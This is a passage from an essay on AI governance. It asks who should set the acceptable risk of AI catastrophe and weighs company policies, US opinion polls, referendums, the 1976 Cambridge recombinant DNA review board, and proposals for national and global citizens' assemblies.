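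AI companies know more than anyone else about their own systems. That is a strong reason to have them help estimate the risk, but it gives them no authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Their knowledge also has gaps. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic left these filters off in exchanges with contractors for 11 months, and then downgraded the risk verdict it had published in February. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but the lapse shows that a company can judge a risk acceptable while mistaken about which of its own safeguards are running.

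A more serious difficulty is that risk estimates are unreliable. If nobody can tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% or 5%, a legal limit of 0.1% may be impossible to enforce, and a company could choose whichever method gave the lowest figure. Schuett and colleagues' participants were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, with an average response of 0.00. But a company that releases a model accepts the risk whether or not it can measure it. When the uncertainty is this large, much depends on who has the burden of proof, as it did in the benzene and Pfizer cases. Legislators could decide openly whether a developer must show that the risk is below the limit or a regulator must show that it is above.

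The companies' best argument against holding themselves to a strict limit alone is competition, since a careful developer that stopped might only make room for careless ones. That is a much better argument for a common limit than for letting each company choose its own. Anthropic largely agrees. It writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and determined which safety arguments were adequate, with countries trying to harmonise their standards. OpenAI supports government rules too, but it also plans to develop industry standards "with or without government support".

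So neither company claims a permanent right to decide, and both have asked governments to do more. But Anthropic's proposal leaves out the hardest part, which is specifying how low the chance of catastrophe must be. Without that figure, a third party cannot tell whether a safety argument is adequate.

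## How a public could decide, and what publics have said so far

The public could supply the limit that AI companies have left out of their policies, if somebody found a good way to ask. Pollsters can ask a sample of people for a quick opinion, or everyone can vote on a question in an election or referendum. A small group can study one question for months, as residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1976 before judging whether genetic experiments at Harvard and MIT were worth the risk.

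### What pollsters have asked about AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. In each, most people wanted AI to move more slowly, with majorities ranging from 55% to 77%.

| Pollster | Date | What people had to judge | Answers in favour of going slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
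| CBS News/YouGov | Mid-September | What AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Quinnipiac | Late September | Whether companies should slow down or stop "until their safety can be evaluated" | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
| AP-NORC | Late September | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Economist/YouGov | Early October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

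Polls by CBS News and Quinnipiac, taken about a week apart, differed by 22 points, far more than sampling error can explain. Part of the difference may come from how the pollsters found their respondents. But Quinnipiac's question also included a reason to slow down and implied that the slowdown would end once somebody had checked the systems. With that wording, 30% wanted companies to stop, compared with 12% without it. Both questions are reasonable, so a politician could cite a respectable poll to show that the public was alarmed or that it was fairly relaxed.

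Party loyalty may also be starting to affect the answers. In January, Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too quickly. In the three autumn polls with a party breakdown, the gap was 22 to 27 points. President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown in September, and some Republicans may have followed his lead, but the questions differed too much between polls to be sure.

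The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll asked 2,000 American adults specifically about superintelligence. About 64% said nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, so it had an interest in the result, but the majority is in line with the other polls. A bigger problem is that respondents had to decide for themselves how much risk counted as "safe".

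Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. Austin contrasts these figures with Sam Altman's remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, and concludes that the vast majority of people would refuse that trade. They might, but the poll didn't measure this. Someone could want a pause because a data centre had raised their electricity bill, and someone who wants regulation may still be willing to accept some bad things for AI's benefits.

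### Thinking a catastrophe likely

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the online magazine ran in late May and early June. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Strangely, more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all those polled, gave priority to other issues.

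The headline's "don't care" overstates these figures. A voter who expects extinction may still choose rent and health care, because those are problems a politician might solve. "Likely" is also a vague word, and some people may say it to a pollster without changing their plans. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives. The answers show at most that these voters tolerate the risk, not that they accept it.

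The poll also can't show what risk the other 73% would accept, since a person can think extinction unlikely and still be horrified by the chance of it.

### Asking about benefits and risks together

Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, came closer to measuring acceptance, though for a far smaller danger. In June 2025 they gave 488 Germans a story about a tenant and a landlord who each take legal advice from an AI, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI mediates without a human judge. Respondents described the risks and benefits they saw, rated how far they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, and explained their rating.

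On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance of AI was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation, both slightly in favour. The EU's AI Act classes AI mediation as high-risk but not AI legal advice, yet the public, on average, accepted them about equally. People who thought AI was fair were more willing to accept it. Neither how much they said they knew about AI nor how often they used it made a significant difference.

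Respondents' explanations are more useful than their average ratings. Some ruled out AI mediation because they thought a machine couldn't grasp the emotional side of a quarrel. Others would accept it on conditions, and one wanted lawyers "sitting in the background". As Fischhoff would expect, that person accepted a different option from the one in the story, a difference that can't be seen from a single rating.

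This kind of rating also mixes the two tasks that the four-step argument separates. The story didn't say how often the AI made mistakes, so respondents had to imagine a rate. Someone who answered 2 may have expected many errors, or expected few but minded them a lot. To measure acceptance alone, researchers would have to give every respondent the same error rate.

### The question that pollsters have not asked

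No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of the public what probability of AI catastrophe they would accept. The nearest thing to evidence is the figures individuals have volunteered, such as Aaronson's 2% and the 20% that a reader told Häggström they would seriously consider.

Surveys should preferably ask people to choose between options rather than name an acceptable risk, because most people have never thought about such a number and would probably pick a round one. Researchers could tell respondents that superintelligence launched now would cure most diseases and carry a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, while waiting 20 years would cut that chance to 1 in 1,000. They could give other groups the same choice with different odds and look for the level of risk at which half of the respondents stopped supporting a launch.

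People find tiny probabilities hard to tell apart. Suppose 30% of respondents would launch at a risk of 1 in 100, 41% at 1 in 1,000, 42% at 1 in 10,000, and 42% at 1 in a million. These invented results would suggest that most respondents had treated the last three risks as "very small". Averaging their answers into a limit would be meaningless, because the limit could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anybody noticing.

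Researchers could check for this by describing one risk in two ways. A 1 in 10,000 chance per year adds up to about 1 in 100 over a century. People who accept the first and refuse the second don't yet have a settled view. Comparing the odds with those of a familiar danger, such as dying on the road, might help, but it also nudges people towards thinking that a risk must be acceptable if drivers run it every day, which is the error in bootstrapping.

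In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) says polls can give only a broad indication of how the public would judge different proposals. That seems right for now. Existing polls are good evidence that most Americans don't want AI companies to go as fast as they can, but they give no basis for choosing between a limit of 1 in 100 and a limit of 1 in a million. Better surveys would become unreliable for risks somewhere below 1 in 1,000.

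### Elections and referendums

Voters in an election choose between candidates who each have views on dozens of subjects. Only 6% of voters count AI among their top two issues, so few candidates will win or lose because of how much extinction risk they would allow. Trump therefore has little fear of losing votes by rejecting a slowdown that most Americans say they want. Elected legislators have the authority to set a limit, and they can question experts, bargain and change their minds. But they lack good information about the limit their voters would choose, and a strong reason to find out.

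A referendum separates one question from the other issues in an election and gives the answer a clear mandate. But somebody has to write the question, and how they write it can matter more than the vote. In 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, Swedes voted on nuclear power. All three options on the ballot would eventually have phased it out, so voters who wanted to keep it permanently had no option to choose. Two options got about 39% each and the third got 19%. Parliament then set a deadline of 2010 for the phase-out, but ten of the country's twelve reactors were still running that year.

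A referendum on superintelligence would have the same weakness. Voters asked whether to permit it "once the risk is acceptable" could all say yes while disagreeing about what risk is acceptable. If the ballot named a maximum risk, such as 1 in 10,000, they could only accept or reject it, and a rejection wouldn't show whether they found it too loose or too strict. Most voters would also decide after a few weeks of advertising, much of it paid for by companies with a lot to lose.

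### The Cambridge experiment

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a new microbe might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. The scientific community imposed its own restrictions on the experiments, according to the Science Museum Group's *Two volumes of transcripts from a hearing*. In 1976, Harvard sought permission to adapt a laboratory for this work. A local weekly published an exposé, and the city council called a hearing.

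The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the hearing on 23 June opened with high school students singing "This Land is Your Land". Harvard and MIT professors then testified before a crowd of residents. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, which it later extended by three months. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, the two highest of the four federal levels. The council also voted to create a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

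Many people advised the Cambridge city manager to fill the board with supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. He told the council in a letter that he had rejected this because it would tend to create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He wanted members who had not taken a side. Under the same letter, the board could ask for the plans of P3 laboratories, seek reports from federal, state and local officials, and answer residents' questions.

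According to Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, the seven residents who served included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides, as a jury would.

In December, they agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead with restrictions. The board allowed work in P3 laboratories if scientists followed its own extra rules as well as the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency for medical research. The board wrote in its report that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1977 that the biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who disagreed about the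 research, both admired the board's work. Wald said the board had "exercised sober judgement".

The council turned the recommendations into a city ordinance in February 1977. It also authorised another citizens' group, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, to oversee the research. That December, three members of the old board advised the new committee on how to monitor the laboratories (Erik J. Dahl, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*, 1977). The feared epidemic never came, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

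A good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was good, but the board's work weakens the claim that laypeople can't handle a technical risk. The members also avoided the difficulty with tiny probabilities. They compared banning the work, allowing it under the federal rules and allowing it under stricter ones, so they never had to name an acceptable chance of an epidemic. They had to judge facts as well as values, because they couldn't decide that the federal rules needed additions without forming a view of how well containment worked.

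The case also has weaknesses. The city manager chose the members, so another manager could have chosen a board that leaned one way. In Cambridge Day's view, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument and the existing data on their side. It is hard to know how much the polish helped. People in Boston, just across the river, would have been exposed to an escaped microbe but had no say.

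The moratorium also kept anyone in Cambridge from running the disputed experiments while the board deliberated. The scientists lost six months but little else. If an AI company stopped for six months, its rivals would carry on unless the same panel could make them stop too.

### Experts set the range and citizens judge the response

The philosopher Jonathan Birch gives panels like the one in Cambridge a more carefully defined job. His book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) is about beings that may be able to feel, such as crabs, lab-grown human brain tissue, and perhaps some AI systems. Scientists disagree about which of them can suffer, and somebody has to decide on precautions while they still disagree.

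In Birch's model, experts first work out which positions the evidence leaves open, a range he calls the zone of reasonable disagreement. They don't vote on which position is right or choose the precautions. A panel of randomly selected citizens then considers possible responses and uses four tests to judge whether each is proportionate to the risk. A response must be permissible in principle, meaning that it doesn't violate a value the panel thinks nobody may override. It must also do enough about the risk (adequacy), not go much further than it has to (reasonable necessity), and be consistent with how society treats comparable risks.

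Suppose experts on AI agreed that the evidence was compatible with any chance of extinction from 1% to 50%. A panel might then consider letting companies continue with outside inspectors, stopping development until the chance is below 1 in 1,000, or banning superintelligence permanently. Members might decide that inspection alone is inadequate because it would leave most of the risk in place, and that a permanent ban is unnecessary if a temporary one would be enough. In applying the consistency test, they would take into account that British regulators don't let a factory expose its neighbours to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year.

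Birch's panel judges particular proposals, whereas Fischhoff's would write general rules in advance. Judging proposals is easier for the members because they can picture what they are discussing, but their decisions are less useful when circumstances change. If a new safety method halved the risk, officials would have to reconvene the panel or guess what it would decide.

The model still requires a judgment about acceptable risk, because members who agree that a response must be "adequate" may disagree about how much is enough. Experts also keep a good deal of power, because they decide which estimates fall inside the zone. The risk would sound lower to the panel if they left out Yampolskiy's 99% and higher if they left out LeCun's near-zero.

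Whoever organises the briefing has similar power. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% about an hour later. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

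These people had chosen to come, and only 89 of about 180 answered both surveys, so they don't represent the public. The average went from 50.5% to 56.9%, a much smaller change than in the median. But the newcomers' answers changed the most, and their confidence also grew the most. A randomly chosen panel would most resemble this group. An equally skilful optimist might have shifted their answers in the opposite direction.

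Cambridge dealt with this by hearing both sides over four months instead of one evening. An organiser could also run several panels at once, with different people choosing the speakers for each. If the panels reached similar limits, the briefing probably hadn't determined the result. If one chose 1 in 50 and another 1 in 100,000, a government would know not to rely on either.

### Why the rest of the public should go along

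The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has a deeper objection, which would apply even if the briefing were perfect. A random sample resembles the public on the first day, but by the last day its members have read the evidence, heard the arguments and perhaps changed their minds, while other citizens have not taken part. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont argues that a government which simply adopts an assembly's conclusions is asking citizens to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove.

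The better an assembly works, the further its members' views may move from the public's. If 100 people began by wanting a ban on superintelligence and ended by accepting a 1% risk, the rest of the public might still want the ban. The assembly could show what people would think if they had studied the question, but that is only hypothetical consent, not the strong public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

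An assembly that set the acceptable chance of human extinction would be doing something closer to making a law for everyone than to deciding one case under a law that others have made, as a jury does. Defenders of assemblies can point out that people obey juries they did not choose, but this difference weakens the comparison.

Lafont thinks assemblies can still help the wider public argue better, for instance by showing people where their opinions might change if they knew more. The Cambridge board fits that role fairly well, because it gave advice and left the decision to an elected council that voters could vote out. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended removing the constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. But governments can ignore an assembly. The French government dropped or weakened many of the proposals made by the country's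 Citizens' Convention on Climate.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related criticism, that research on assemblies pays too little attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly disbands after it reports, so if a company exceeded its limit two years later, somebody else would have to notice and object.

### A citizens' assembly for the whole world

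No council could do for superintelligence what Cambridge's did for recombinant DNA, because its authority would end at a border. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, have therefore argued for a global assembly. They and a colleague made an early case for random selection in a magazine article, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

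*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a process might work. The first tier would run through AI companies, because ChatGPT alone has more than a billion monthly users and no government can reach so many people. Chatbots would ask users what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online. In the third, countries would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly could approve, change or replace the earlier drafts.

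Some evidence suggests that the first two tiers are practical. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in a single week. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Neither exercise dealt with anything as grave as extinction, and neither gave participants power over the company that ran it.

Landemore concedes that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers are biased themselves. She cites an investigation by The Economist in which some models gave answers more secular or individualist than those of any society. She also concedes that the companies would control the tools that recorded the public's opinion of them. She hopes that the slower tiers would correct these faults, as later generations extended constitutions that only men had written. That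 hope is less reassuring for a decision about extinction, because there might be no chance to revise it.

Her questions would also need to include one about what chance of catastrophe is acceptable. People asked what AI should never do will presumably say that it should never kill everyone, but writing that into a constitution doesn't settle how much risk of it to accept. A forum post, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, suggests that an assembly could more usefully set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. If the assembly had already chosen the highest tolerable risk, it would not have to meet while a dangerous system was running.

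In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (September 2026) describe two races, one between laboratories and one between the United States and China. They point out that American companies and officials use the second as their excuse for not slowing the first. Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people take them for, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can bring down a stag only if everybody stays at their post, and any of them can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and they settle for hares only if they stop trusting one another.

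The difference matters because trust can solve a stag hunt. Suppose each country values a shared slowdown at 10 and racing at 6 whatever the other does, and gets nothing if it slows down while the other races. Slowing down is the better choice for a country that is more than 60% sure its rival will do the same. If inspections raised its confidence from 50% to 90%, it would switch from racing to slowing down without anyone forcing it to.

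Landemore and Tang say this assurance needs verification and a witness that all sides believe. Outside evaluators with access to the laboratories could provide the verification. But the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust their verdict. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and draws its authority from being independent of both the laboratories and national governments. It would not be a world government and would have no police.

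This depends first on whether the race really is a stag hunt. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 6, a country would do better to race even if it were certain that its rival had slowed down. Hendrix quotes Trump telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that Trump values winning alone very highly. Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead isn't worth much if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may well be right, but that depends on how likely ruin is, so the two governments would have to agree at least roughly on that likelihood before they could trust each other.

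Independence would also be hard to achieve. If an assembly of 1,000 people matched the world's population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. Organisers would need the Chinese government's permission to recruit the Chinese members, who might not feel free to contradict it. The US government might dismiss an assembly with only 4% American members. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists designs that need less cooperation from governments, including one in which local partners hold separate dialogues under a common framework and combine the results. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began from similar ideas, is trying to attach such assemblies to international talks on AI. These versions would be easier to start, but both governments could also ignore them more easily.
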